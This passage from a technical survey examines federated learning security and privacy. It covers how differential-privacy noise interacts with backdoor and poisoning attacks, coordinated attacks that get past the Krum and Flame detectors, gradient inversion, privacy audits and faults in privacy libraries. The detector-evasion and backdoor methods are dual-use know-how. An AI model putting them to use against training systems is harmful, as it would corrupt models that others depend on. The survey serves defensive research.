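*Papaya* (2021) has clients agree on keys with a trusted program inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, instead of with each other. The server passes on the program's signed key-exchange messages, and if it substituted its own, the signature check would fail. Each client sends its masked update to the server and an encrypted seed for its mask to the enclave, which reveals only the sum of the masks. The signature proves that the client is dealing with the enclave, but does not by itself prove that the other clients are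 real.

### What recent papers assume about the channel

Papers can mean very different things by protecting updates in transit. *MedHE* (Yesmin, 2025) assumes an attacker who can read all the traffic between hospitals and the server, for instance from a compromised router or an internet provider. It relies on homomorphic encryption to hide the contents and excludes active interception and timing attacks from its threat model. The table compares *MedHE* with three papers from 2026 and with the attack by Severi and colleagues.

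| Source | Reading | Dropping | Replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesmin | All links, but only encrypted data | Excluded | Excluded |
| *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* | Prevented by TLS | Not in the threat model | Not in the threat model |
| *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* | Some links, never all at once | Excluded | Prevented by authenticated channels |
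| Gül and colleagues | All links, with part of each update unencrypted | Not tested | Tested |
| Severi and colleagues | Timing and participants only, in the realistic case | Tested | Not tested |

It is reasonable to assume that connections use TLS, which is widely available and adds little overhead, but a system's privacy can depend on it in ways that are easy to miss. In *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning*, the hospitals acting as clients encrypt their updates so that the server cannot read them, but they all share the same decryption key. Only TLS stops a curious hospital from reading an update it intercepts from another hospital. A single stolen copy of the key would remove the encryption beneath TLS for every client.

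The assumption that an eavesdropper sees only some links is harder to defend. The system in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* splits each noisy update into random-looking shares and sends one to each of several intermediate servers. For example, a client working modulo 100 could split 12 into 45, 80 and 87, which add up to 212, or 12 modulo 100. Any two of the shares reveal nothing about the third or the original value. The paper relies on this splitting, rather than on encrypted connections, to keep updates confidential.

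But all of a client's shares normally leave its home or office through the same router and internet provider. An attacker there can collect the complete set without watching anyone else's connection. Encrypting each share for its intermediate server would keep the attacker from reading it and add little overhead. Even without encryption, the update is protected by the noise the client added before splitting it. In the paper, each client adds the full amount of noise needed for local differential privacy, so the attacker would recover only a noisy update with the same privacy guarantee as under ordinary local noise.

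## What noise does to tampering with updates

If an attacker replaces the updates of k clients and the server accepts the replacements as genuine, the attacker has the same influence on the model as k malicious clients, because the server receives the same messages in both cases. Experiments with malicious clients therefore also show what a man-in-the-middle could do with forged updates. TLS and signatures make it hard to forge updates from the network, but an attacker with a stolen key or a compromised phone can get around them.

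The attacker may want to ruin the model or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. For example, an image classifier might label any picture with a white square in one corner as a cat but otherwise work normally.

### The limit that central noise sets

With central noise, the server clips every update it receives, including forged ones, and then adds noise to the sum. Clipping limits how far k forged updates can shift the sum relative to the noise. The same calculation therefore bounds both how much the model reveals about k clients and how much those clients can influence it.

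Suppose that the finished model labels a certain marked picture as a cat with probability p if nobody tampers, and with probability q if somebody does. An observer could treat that label as a test for tampering. The test would have a false-positive rate of p and a true-positive rate of q. No test can beat the trade-off curve for Gaussian noise, and k contributions together have the parameter kμ, so

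q ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + kμ)

The table shows how far malicious clients can raise a probability of 1%. With three clients and μ = 1, for example, the z-score rises by 3, from −2.33 to 0.67, which corresponds to a probability of 75%.

| Malicious clients | Highest probability with μ = 0.5 | Highest probability with μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 37% |
| 3 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 57% | 99.6% |

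The same limit applies to a backdoor's average success rate over many test images. So central noise can stop one or two attackers from reliably producing an unlikely outcome, but it guarantees very little against five attackers.

For an attacker who replaces honest updates instead of adding extra ones, μ is twice the value for adding or removing a client.

A network attacker can also target different clients in each round. Suppose replacing one update gives μ = 0.1 in a single round, and no client takes part more than once. Each client then has a total μ of 0.1, but for an attacker who replaces one update in each of 100 rounds, the total is √100 × 0.1 = 1. Random sampling doesn't necessarily lower μ against this attacker, who can pick victims from the clients the server has already selected.

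### Why the limit fails when clients add the noise

With local or distributed noise, an attacker who replaces a client's finished message discards both the clipping and the noise, so nothing limits the size of the replacement. The sum still contains the other clients' noise, but a large enough forgery outweighs it.

The server can restore a limit on message length by clipping the noisy messages again, but this limit is usually weak. If a model has d parameters and updates are clipped to length C, local noise with a standard deviation of σC in each coordinate has a length of about σC√d. With a million parameters and σ = 1, an honest message is about 1,000 times as long as the longest clipped update. The server has to accept messages of that length to leave honest ones intact, and the attacker can use the full length for the forged signal.

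In a round with 100 clients, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 10C, so a single forged message of length 1,000C has a μ of about 100. Stricter clipping doesn't help, because it shrinks the honest messages and their noise by the same factor. In general, μ for one forged message is roughly √(d/M), where d is the number of model parameters and M is the number of clients in the round. This is a useful limit only for small models with many clients. For example, μ is about 0.3 with 1,000 parameters and 10,000 clients. With secure aggregation, the server cannot clip individual messages because it never sees them.

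### Early evidence that noise weakens backdoors

In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2022), Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro tested both placements of noise against four backdoors. The first made a model read handwritten digits (EMNIST) as 0 when one pixel was changed, and the second made a model label red cars as cats (CIFAR-10). The third made a model trained on Reddit comments finish sentences about London with the attacker's chosen words, and the fourth made a model classify tweets containing "I feel great" as negative (Sentiment140).

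In the first set of experiments, one attacker took part in each of 300 rounds. The attacker enlarged its update so that averaging would produce the backdoored model. In a round of 24 clients with equal amounts of data, as with EMNIST, this means multiplying the update by 24.

The table shows how often the backdoor worked, with accuracy on the normal task in brackets. The Reddit backdoor figures are averages over three sentences. The privacy budgets were between ε = 1.2 and ε = 3. Everyone, including the attacker, added the local noise.

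| Dataset | No defence | Clipping alone | Local noise | Central noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 88% (92%) | 7% (90%) | 10% (62–69%) | 6% (78%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% (84%) | 26% (about 84%) | 10% (67%) | 8% (78%) |
| Reddit | 81% (19%) | 64% (20%) | 48% (15%) | 43% (16%) |
| Sentiment140 | 95% (80%) | 43% (about 80%) | 20% (58%) | 15% (55%) |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that both kinds of noise protect better than earlier defences, but much of the protection comes from clipping. On EMNIST, clipping to a norm of 3 was almost as effective without noise as with central noise, and accuracy fell far less without the noise. With a clipping norm of 5, the backdoor worked 37% of the time without noise and 38% of the time with weaker central noise. Noise made a clear difference on CIFAR-10 and Reddit, where the clipping norm was 10 both with and without it. The Sentiment140 result is weak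 evidence, since an accuracy of 55% is close to guessing when there are only two answers.

The formula for q does not explain these results. The stated privacy budgets apply when the server picks clients at random, but the attacker took part in every round. With the noise multiplier of 2.5 listed for EMNIST, 300 rounds give μ = √300/2.5, or about 6.9, which allows almost any success rate. The experiments therefore show only that noise and clipping weakened this attack, and a better one might still succeed.

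Noise helped less when there were more attackers. In a second EMNIST experiment, all 100 clients took part in every round. Central noise reduced the success rate of 10 attackers from 67% to 20%. Local noise reduced the success rate of 30 attackers from 97% to 35%, while accuracy on the normal task fell from 96% to 70%.

The 30 attackers in that last test added noise like everyone else. When attackers left out the noise but honest clients added it, the backdoor worked better than it did with no defence. Naseri and colleagues explain that training without noise gives the attackers a wider choice of updates and so a larger influence on the average. Local noise therefore protects against someone who can poison a phone's data but cannot change its software, though it may help an attacker who replaces the finished update.

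### The same noise against inference attacks

Naseri and colleagues also tested whether the defences stop attackers from learning about clients' data. In the membership inference tests, four participants trained on images (CIFAR-100), shopping records (Purchase100) or hospital discharge records (Texas100).

To learn more, the attackers tampered with training by altering the shared model so that it did worse on a target record. If another participant had that record, training on it quickly corrected the error, which revealed that the record was in the training data. The server could strengthen the attack by cutting one participant off from the others' updates. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

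| Attacker | Defence | CIFAR-100 | Purchase100 | Texas100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | None | 91% | 82% | 71% |
| Server | Local noise, ε = 8.6 | 53% | 62% | 59% |
| Participant | None | 75% | 68% | 66% |
| Participant | Clipping alone | 74% | 67% | 65% |
| Participant | Local noise, ε = 8.6 | 55% | 54% | 58% |
| Participant | Central noise, ε = 5.8 | 52% | 55% | 52% |

Clipping did almost nothing here, although it had provided much of the protection against backdoors. It limits a client's influence, but the clipped update still depends on the client's data. Noise worked much better but reduced the model's accuracy, for example from 82% to 68% on CIFAR-100 with local noise.

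These attacks fell well short of what the privacy budgets allow. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 8.6 corresponds to a μ of about 1.8, which permits up to 81% correct answers. The budget for central noise may also understate the privacy loss. If all four participants joined every round, the noise multiplier of 0.8 listed for CIFAR-100 would reach ε = 5.8 in about one round.

Noise failed against property inference, in which the attacker looks for a characteristic shared by many of a client's records. Between 5 and 30 participants trained a model to recognise gender from photographs of faces, and the attacker tried to infer the race of the people in one participant's photographs. The attacker computed gradients from photographs with and without the property, and trained a classifier to tell the two sets of gradients apart.

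Naseri and colleagues scored this attack on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. With five participants, it scored 0.97 without noise, 0.95 with local noise (ε = 10.7) and 0.94 with central noise (ε = 8.1). With 30 participants, the attack was no better than guessing even without a defence.

The local noise was meant to protect individual photographs, not traits of a participant's whole collection. Central noise did cover the whole collection, but at ε = 8.1 it was too weak to stop the attack. At ε = 4.7, the gender classifier stopped working properly, with 59% accuracy for five participants. A small group of hospitals could face the same problem if each wanted to hide a characteristic of its patients.

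### Noise can hide malicious updates

Servers can also defend against tampering by comparing updates and discarding suspicious ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this together with local noise in *Your Privacy My Cloak* and found that the noise makes malicious updates harder to detect.

The simulation had 120 clients, of which 30 took part in each round. Six of the 30 were malicious, and half of each malicious client's data carried the backdoor. Honest clients added noise during local training to protect individual records, with ε = 5 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and tweets, and ε = 20 for two sets of colour photographs. The server used one of six detectors, including Krum, which keeps updates that lie close to one another, Flame, which groups updates by direction, and FLShield, which has other clients vote on updates.

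Without noise, malicious updates resemble one another more than honest ones do, because they all push the model towards the same backdoor. Noise hides this similarity. In a model with many parameters, the noise vector is much longer than the update, and two independent noise vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so all the noisy updates look about equally different from one another.

Attackers who add noise as the protocol requires are harder to detect, but the noise weakens their own backdoor. If they leave it out, the backdoor stays strong but their updates stand out. Li and colleagues show that colluding clients can avoid this tradeoff by coordinating their disguises. Each update looks as noisy as an honest one, but the disguises cancel when the server adds the updates together. The table shows how often the backdoor worked on MNIST with ε = 1.

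| What the attackers do | No detector | DeepSight | Krum | Flame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add noise honestly | 77% | 84% | 42% | 65% |
| Leave out the noise | 99.7% | 13% | 100% | 13% |
| Coordinate their disguises | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Against some attacks, Krum did worse than using no detector. When attackers left the noise out of their updates, Krum kept 98% of the malicious updates but only 42% of the honest ones, because the malicious updates were closest together.

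At the default budgets, the coordinated attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against the six detectors. Attackers who added noise honestly averaged 57.5%, and those who left it out averaged 51.9%. The MNIST results are the most convincing because those models still recognised about 90% of digits. The CIFAR-10 models classified only about 27% of photographs correctly even at ε = 20, and few people would use a model that inaccurate.

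The attack also needs several malicious clients in the same round. When the server selected clients at random, success rates were between 81% and 98% with 10% of clients malicious. With 5% malicious, success on MNIST ranged from 21% to 72%, depending on the defence. An attacker would struggle to control 5% of a keyboard app's users, but two compromised hospitals in a group of ten make up 20% of the clients.

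Stronger privacy helped the attackers because the added noise hid their tampering. On MNIST, the coordinated attack succeeded almost every time against Krum, Flame and FreqFed at ε = 5, but less than 15% of the time against each at ε = 10, where there was less noise.

Li and colleagues examined several countermeasures, and all had serious costs:

- Discarding a random share of the updates disrupts the coordination, but it reduced the model's accuracy more than the attack's success.
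- A strict deadline could exclude attackers who need time to coordinate. By their estimate, an honest client needs about 5.9 seconds and a colluding one about 6.7, so slow phones or connections would exclude honest clients too.
- Central noise on top of the local noise reduced the attack's success from 99.9% to 42%, but accuracy fell from 88% to 11%, which is about what guessing would achieve with ten digits.

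Using only central noise avoids this problem, because a trusted server can inspect the original updates and attackers have no client noise to imitate. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that detectors need. Like local noise, it protects updates from the server but makes tampering harder for the server to notice.

Another possible defence is to repair the model after aggregation, as *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The server first removes or limits updates that differ strongly from the rest, then trains the model further on a small clean dataset to remove weaker backdoors. The three best combinations of these steps withstood an attacker who saw every honest update in advance. However, two of them use Flame and Krum, which the coordinated attack evaded under noise. Further training might still remove a backdoor that gets past them, but it works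 best against weak attacks, and this one is strong.

### Ruining the model under local noise

An attacker who only wants to make the model useless has an easier task. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested three systems with local noise. Two of the 20 clients were malicious and adjusted the model to increase its error.

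In the system based on Naseri and colleagues' method, attackers raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 5% to 85%, even though they knew only their own data and added the required noise. Random messages raised it to only 31%. Attackers who knew how many clients took part were able to compensate for the honest updates and raise the error rate to 89%, about the same as guessing.

The server in these tests averaged the messages without clipping them. With central noise and μ = 1, two malicious clients could raise the probability of a failure from 1% to at most 37%, but the local noise gave no comparable protection.

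Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages the updates closest to the others, defended much better against the simpler attacks. With three malicious clients out of 20, the error on pictures of clothing was at most 31%, compared with about 22% without an attack. Wang and colleagues then gave the attackers access to every honest client's noisy message, which they assume the attackers intercept on the network. The attackers could then keep their updates just close enough to the honest ones for the server to accept them. In two of the three systems, three malicious clients pushed the error above 60%, and four pushed it to nearly 80%.

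This attacker is stronger than most malicious clients, because TLS normally keeps one client from reading another's messages. But the example shows that encryption also helps against tampering, because an attacker can learn from even a noisy message which updates the server is likely to accept.

More noise again made tampering easier. The main tests of two systems used loose privacy budgets, ε = 13 for digits and clothing and ε = 85 for CIFAR-10. When Wang and colleagues tightened the budget to ε = 0.75, which requires more noise, one or two malicious clients out of 20 severely damaged both systems, even with robust aggregation. This may be partly because the strong noise had already slowed training, which made the model easier to disrupt.

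### Tampering to learn other clients' data

A client can also tamper with training to learn more about other clients. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* with ten clients, one of them malicious, and an honest server. The attacker never sees another client's update, but it can subtract one version of the shared model from the next to recover the combined update. It then searches for images that would produce that update, using a neural network already trained to generate images.

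Gradient inversion works better on poorly trained models, so the attacker tries to keep the model from improving. In the most effective version, the attacker reversed the sign of the gradient it sent. This lowered the final model's accuracy on handwritten digits from 81% to 48%, and the attacker's reconstructions had smaller errors than those of a client that only watched.

Some defences helped the attacker reconstruct the data. During the first 20 rounds, stronger local noise led to smaller reconstruction errors, which Yue and colleagues attribute to slower training. Later, the strongest noise hid the data better. Robust aggregation could also help the attacker, because discarding updates leaves fewer of them mixed together and can slow training further. In some tests, a poorly chosen defence improved the reconstructions by 10–15%. Other combinations worked as intended, such as taking the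 median of the updates instead of their average, which made reversed gradients less useful to the attacker on pictures of clothing.

These results are a good reason to test defences together, but they are weak evidence that the attacker recovered individual people's images. For a client that only watched, the average pixel error in the first round was 0.29 for digits and 0.33 for clothing. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a plain grey picture would have errors of about 0.31 and 0.35. The examples show recognisable shapes, but a network trained to generate images can produce a plausible digit or shirt without much information about the original image.

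Tampering by a client or the server does not weaken the guarantee that local noise gives. The strongest noise had a reported budget of ε = 1.2, or a μ of about 0.3. If that budget is correct, an attacker who accepts 1% false positives could identify only about 2% of the records that were in the training data.

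## What white-box knowledge gives the attacker, and what must stay secret

A curious client can recover the noisy sum of each round's updates by subtracting one version of the shared model from the next. This does not weaken the guarantee, because the standard calculation of μ already assumes an attacker who sees every noisy step. *One-Shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) describes this attacker as someone who knows all other users' data, every intermediate model and every detail of the algorithm except the values of the noise. The architecture, clipping norm, noise multiplier and learning rate can therefore be public.

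White-box knowledge brings an attacker closer to the limit set by μ, but not past it. But the noise itself must stay secret, and in some systems so must the list of clients that took part in each round.

### Three levels of access

The published μ for a whole training run normally holds against participating clients, who see every intermediate model. It also holds against an outsider who has only the final model, because that model results from the same noisy steps.

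Against an attacker who sees each client's noisy update, such as the server under local noise, the relevant privacy loss is that of a single message. In the earlier round of 100 clients with distributed noise, this was about 10 instead of 1.

The names for these levels vary. *Beyond Membership* (2025) uses "white-box" for attackers who see the intermediate models and "hidden-state" for those who see only the final one. A "black-box" attacker can only plant examples before training and observe how the finished model responds to them. Someone who can read every weight of the final model, but sees no intermediate ones, is therefore a hidden-state attacker, although many security engineers would call them white-box.

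### How an audit turns guesses into a lower limit

A privacy proof gives an upper limit on leakage, and an audit gives a lower limit by attacking a real training run. Most audits target DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), the standard private training method. It clips each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise at every step.

The auditor inserts a known test contribution, called a canary, and tries to tell from the output whether it was there. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) computed two noisy sums at every step, one with the canary and one without. Their canary was a gradient of length C with a single non-zero coordinate, so it hardly overlapped with the real gradients. They scored each sum by how far it pointed in the canary's direction. After rescaling, the scores average 1 with the canary and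 0 without it, and the noise gives them a standard deviation of σ. Guessing "present" whenever the score exceeds a threshold is the same test that defines μ.

Suppose σ = 1 and the auditor collects 1,000 scores of each kind. With a threshold of 0.5, about 309 scores in each group fall on the wrong side. The true error rates could be somewhat higher than 30.9%, so the auditor uses the top of a 95% confidence interval, about 34%, for both. The lower limit is then

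μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − false-positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-negative rate) ≈ 0.41 + 0.41 ≈ 0.83

At δ = 10⁻⁵ this corresponds to an ε of about 3.5, while the true value for μ = 1 is about 4.4. More scores would narrow the gap.

Earlier auditors put the error rates directly into the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy. With that method, the same counts would give only ε ≥ ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.7, because the definition allows for much worse mechanisms than Gaussian noise. In one comparison by Nasr and colleagues, the direct method needed 100 million observations to reach the theoretical ε, while the conversion through μ came close with 1,000. The conversion is valid only if the leakage follows the Gaussian curve, so the auditor has to know how the algorithm adds its noise.

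Nasr and colleagues had access to every training step when they audited a CIFAR-10 image classifier with a theoretical ε of 8. Their lower bound on ε was 7.09 using a Bayesian credible interval and 5.80 using a more conservative confidence interval, whereas an earlier audit of the same kind had found less than 1. The results were similar for shopping records and for images made of random pixels, so the leakage did not depend on unusual training data. In these audits, the attacker could insert any gradient, as a malicious client can. When the attacker could insert only images, the audit still came close to the theoretical value for ε below 10, but only with one of the two image networks.

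This method takes two training runs instead of thousands, because every step supplies new scores. Other auditors need only one run because they use many canaries. They flip a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, train the model once, and then guess which canaries were included. At μ = 1, the best guesser is right 69% of the time on average, so 7,500 correct guesses out of 10,000 would be strong evidence that μ is greater than 1.

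All the guesses come from the same model and may depend on one another, so the usual statistics don't apply. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, proved that dependent guesses can't be more accurate than independent ones under the same guarantee, so auditors can calculate as if the guesses were independent. They also let the auditor keep only the most confident guesses and correct for their higher expected accuracy. On simple test mechanisms, theirs was the first one-run method to reach the theoretical value when δ is above zero, including for noise combined with random sampling. For DP-SGD, its lower bounds were higher than those of two earlier one-run methods.

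### Audits of federated learning

In federated learning, a single training run can take weeks, and the auditor usually can't see the clients' data. Andrew and colleagues therefore add 1,000 canary clients. Each canary has its own random update, scaled to the full clipping length, and sends it every time it takes part. In a model with millions of parameters, random directions are almost perpendicular to one another and to the real updates, so the canaries can be designed without knowledge of the task.

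After training, the auditor measures the cosine of the angle between each canary and the final model. For a canary that never took part, the cosine is close to zero, with a standard deviation of one over the square root of the number of parameters. Larger values mean traces of the canaries remain in the model. To model an attacker who sees every round, the auditor instead compares each canary with the model's change in each round and keeps the highest cosine.

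Andrew and colleagues tested this on a model with 4.1 million parameters that predicts the next word in posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. Each of 341,000 clients took part in one of 2,048 rounds. The canaries reduced accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

| Noise multiplier | Theoretical ε | Estimated ε, all steps visible | Estimated ε, final model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
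| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |

These figures are estimates, not lower limits, so one of them can exceed the theoretical value. The lower limits from the same data are much smaller, because a test with 1,000 canaries cannot give a lower limit above about ε = 6.2, even if the attacker identifies every canary. At a theoretical ε of 100, the lower limits were 5.05 when the attacker saw every step and 0.69 when it saw only the final model.

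An attacker who sees individual noisy updates can learn as much as the privacy budget allows. *Measuring Lower Bounds of Local Differential Privacy via Adversary Instantiations* (Matsumoto, Liew and colleagues, 2022) audited a form of non-Gaussian local noise. The client sends a random direction, which lies on the same side as its gradient with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 98.2% at ε = 4. In the test, a client holds one of two gradients, and the attacker tries to tell which one from the noisy message.

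At a theoretical ε of 4, the measured ε was 3.99 when the two gradients pointed in opposite directions. It was 4.07 when the server also supplied a model designed to produce long gradients, which exceeds 4 only because of sampling error. With two ordinary images and no tampering, it was 0.94. Attackers who saw only the updated model generally learned much less.

Matsumoto and colleagues suggest two ways to justify a larger ε. One is to send the messages through a secure aggregator, or through a shuffler that mixes them so the server can't tell who sent which. The other is to stop anyone from manipulating gradients, which is hard to guarantee with an untrusted server because the server chooses the model that produces them. The low figure for ordinary images is therefore a poor basis for choosing the noise.

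### What the final model reveals

Audits of the final model alone often find little leakage. Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with a canary image and 1,000 without it, all with a theoretical ε of 8, and compared how confidently each model gave the canary its label. The audit's lower limit on ε was about 1.6 for the best CIFAR-10 network and lower elsewhere, and for random images the audit found no leakage.

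Some noise was still necessary. With clipping but no noise, the same kind of audit gave lower limits between 23 and 41, and the highest it could establish with 2,000 models was 44. Clipping had also given almost no protection against the membership inference attacks of Naseri and colleagues.

Later audits make it risky to use less noise just because a system releases only its final model. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reviews two audits that came close to the theoretical value using the final model alone. In one, the canary was an ordinary planted image rather than an arbitrary gradient. So the small values in the earlier audits were at least partly due to weak attacks.

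Modi and colleagues also show that a training method can lower the measured ε without changing the theoretical ε. Their method regularly scores every example, for instance by the length of its gradient, and drops those with the highest scores. The theoretical ε stays the same because each score depends only on the example itself and the noisy model. In existing audits with planted images, the measured ε fell almost to zero.

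They conclude that either the true leakage is lower than the theory predicts or the audits miss some of it. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because auditors typically plant mislabelled or otherwise odd images, which such a filter is good at finding. Canaries designed to get past the filter also leaked less than they did without it, but a stronger attack may exist.

### The noise and its seeds

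Noise protects a contribution only if the attacker cannot subtract it. Computers generate noise from a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence. Anyone with the seed and the software can regenerate the noise and remove it from the released models, even years later. A server that adds central noise should therefore protect its seeds as carefully as the raw updates, and it shouldn't log them, even to let engineers repeat the run.

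The seed must also be hard to guess. Nasr and colleagues tested a faulty program whose seed had only 100 possible values. An attacker can subtract each of the 100 possible noise vectors and check which result is a plausible update. The audit through μ showed that the claimed ε = 1.27 for one step was wrong, while two older methods missed the fault.

A similar fault appeared in an official example for JAX, Google's machine-learning software, which used the same seed for different parts of the model. Suppose two parameters should change by 0.3 and 0.1, and both receive the same noise of 5.2. The attacker sees 5.5 and 5.3 and can subtract them to get the exact difference, 0.2, however strong the noise is. Using the same seed in two rounds likewise reveals the exact difference between those rounds.

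### Who took part in each round

The extra privacy from random sampling depends on keeping each round's participants secret. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether Alice's phone holds a particular message. If it does, her update has length C in a known direction; otherwise, her update is zero. The noise multiplier is 1, and the server includes each phone in a round with probability 1%.

If the attacker doesn't know who took part, a test with a 1% false-positive rate hardly works in a single round. In 99% of cases, Alice's phone was not included, and the test raises an alarm only 1% of the time. In the other 1%, it does so 9.2% of the time. The true-positive rate is therefore

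0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 9.2% ≈ 1.08%

An attacker who knows that her phone took part gets the full 9.2%.

The difference grows over many rounds. For T rounds with sampling probability q, a common approximation is

μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

With 1,000 rounds, this gives μ of about 0.41 and a true-positive rate of roughly 3%. Alice's phone takes part in about ten of those rounds. An attacker who knows which ones can ignore the rest, which raises μ to √10, or about 3.2, and the true-positive rate to 80%, even though the models and the noise are the same. Nasr and colleagues warn that approximations like this can understate the privacy loss considerably, so a published ε should come from a more exact numerical calculation.

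The Stack Overflow audit probably shows the same effect. The theoretical ε of 30 applies to an attacker who knows which round the target took part in. With a noise multiplier of 0.2317, the canary stands out in that round by about 4.3 standard deviations. But the audit took the highest score across all 2,048 rounds, and noise alone typically reaches about 3.4 standard deviations in that many rounds, which would explain why the estimate fell to 2.69. With a noise multiplier of 0.0986, the signal is about 10 standard deviations and easy to find in any round.

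The server normally knows who took part, and a network observer can often work it out, so the discount applies only against other clients and outsiders who lack that information. Under local noise, where the server is the attacker, a client should calculate its μ without the discount.

Training also has to use the sampling method that the privacy calculation assumes. The usual formula assumes that each example or client enters each round independently, with the same probability. Modi and colleagues describe a common practice of shuffling the data into fixed batches but still quoting this formula, although the theorem behind it doesn't cover shuffling.

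### Training without the sampling discount

Google trains its Gboard models with DP-FTRL because a server cannot draw truly random samples of phones. This method and a related one, matrix factorisation, don't rely on random sampling to reduce the privacy loss, because they coordinate the noise across rounds. They use the fact that the current model depends on the running total of all updates so far, not on each round's sum separately. With independent noise in every round, the noise in this total keeps growing, and after 1,023 rounds its standard deviation is √1,023 σC, or about 32σC.

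The original form of DP-FTRL adds noise to the sums of blocks of one, two, four, eight and more rounds. To get the total after seven rounds, the server adds the noisy sums for rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7, so the total contains three draws of noise instead of seven.

In a run of 1,024 rounds, each round belongs to 11 blocks, so a client that takes part once appears in 11 noisy sums. To keep the same μ, the noise must be √11 (about 3.3) times as strong. But each running total needs at most ten blocks, so its noise is at most √10 × 3.3σC, or about 10.5σC, instead of 32σC. Matrix factorisation generalises this by calculating in advance how the noise in each round should partly cancel the noise from earlier rounds.

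These guarantees hold even if the attacker knows who took part in every round. They instead require a limit on how often each client takes part, and sometimes a minimum gap between its rounds. Enforcing the limit matters because Andrew and colleagues found that their estimates of privacy loss rose sharply when each canary took part two, four or eight times. The server also has to keep its noise secret for longer, because it reuses that noise, or the seeds that produce it, in later rounds.

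### Faults in the software

These calculations assume that the software clips contributions and adds noise correctly. Nasr and colleagues planted faults in a program that claimed ε = 1.27 for one step. In one version, the program averaged the gradients before clipping them, so a single very large gradient could determine the result. Their audit found ε above 35. In another version, the noise was slightly too weak, and the audit detected this when the true ε was only 1.57. Such a fault can arise when several machines each add noise to their own average before combining the results. An audit of single steps would probably miss a fault in how the program selects its batches.

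*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for finding faults without attacking a finished model. The tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset and replays the recorded outputs. If anything outside the noisy steps still changes, private data have leaked into a part of the program that should not depend on them. The tool also checks whether the input to each noisy step changes by more than the program's stated limit.

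Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 violations. Most of the affected code produces statistics or synthetic data rather than training neural networks. One function clipped a copy of the data but computed its result from the unclipped original. Another could set the noise to zero, and a third used the privacy budget twice but counted it once. The faults differ in severity, and one leaked no data but made a library's privacy accounting more cautious than necessary.

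The audits found no violations in the tested parts of JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy, Google's differential privacy library, PipelineDP and OpenDP. The tests covered only certain datasets and code paths, so they do not prove that these libraries are correct. The count of faults in the other libraries is also incomplete, because each audit stopped at the first fault it found.

Many libraries also mishandled NaN, a special value for "not a number". Any comparison with NaN is false, so a check for contributions longer than C can let it through. The sum then becomes NaN, whatever the noise, and reveals that someone contributed such a value. Among the libraries tested, only Google's handled these inputs correctly every time.

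The most relevant finding for model training concerns Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD, which calculates the expected batch size from the number of records in the private dataset and divides the noisy sum by it. Dividing by a fixed public number would be harmless, but this number can change when one person joins the dataset. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces how the divisor changed over the library's history. An early version used the actual batch size, later ones used the expected size, and versions 1.5 onwards use the expected size rounded down.

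Dividing by the rounded batch size leaks information because it also scales the noise. If one extra record raises the rounded batch size from 999 to 1,000, the noise becomes 0.1% weaker. In a model with a million parameters, an attacker who can subtract the other contributions can measure the strength of the noise to within about 0.07%. A single step therefore gives some evidence of the extra record, even if its own gradient is zero. The measurement is more precise in models with more parameters.

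Wang and colleagues audited four training programs, three of them built on Opacus, and all leaked more than their claimed guarantee allowed. They used small datasets because such audits take a lot of computation. Cebere and colleagues regard the fault as a violation for small datasets and note that its effect shrinks as the dataset grows, but Wang and colleagues argue from their mathematical analysis that the guarantee can be much weaker than claimed even for large ones. The example supports them in the worst case, because the step from 999 to 1,000 is equally visible whether the dataset holds ten thousand records or ten million. For most dataset sizes, though, one more record would not change the rounded number. Developers can avoid the question by choosing the divisor without looking at the data.

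## What the attacker knows about the data beforehand

An attacker who has narrowed a photograph down to ten candidates needs only a little information from an update to pick the right one. Noise that stops an attacker with no prior knowledge, who has to recover every pixel, may not stop an attacker with that list. The limit that μ sets on membership inference applies to both, but it doesn't directly measure how well either could reconstruct the photograph.

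### Kinds of prior knowledge

An attacker knows at least the format of the data, such as the 3,072 colour values of a small photograph, each between 0 and 255. Most of the searches described earlier start from little more than this.

A public dataset similar to the clients' data is more useful. Someone attacking a face-recognition system can collect photographs of other people. Carletti and colleagues consider this realistic because the server knows what the clients are training for. The attacker can then use the photographs to train a generative model, which produces similar new images, and search only among plausible faces.

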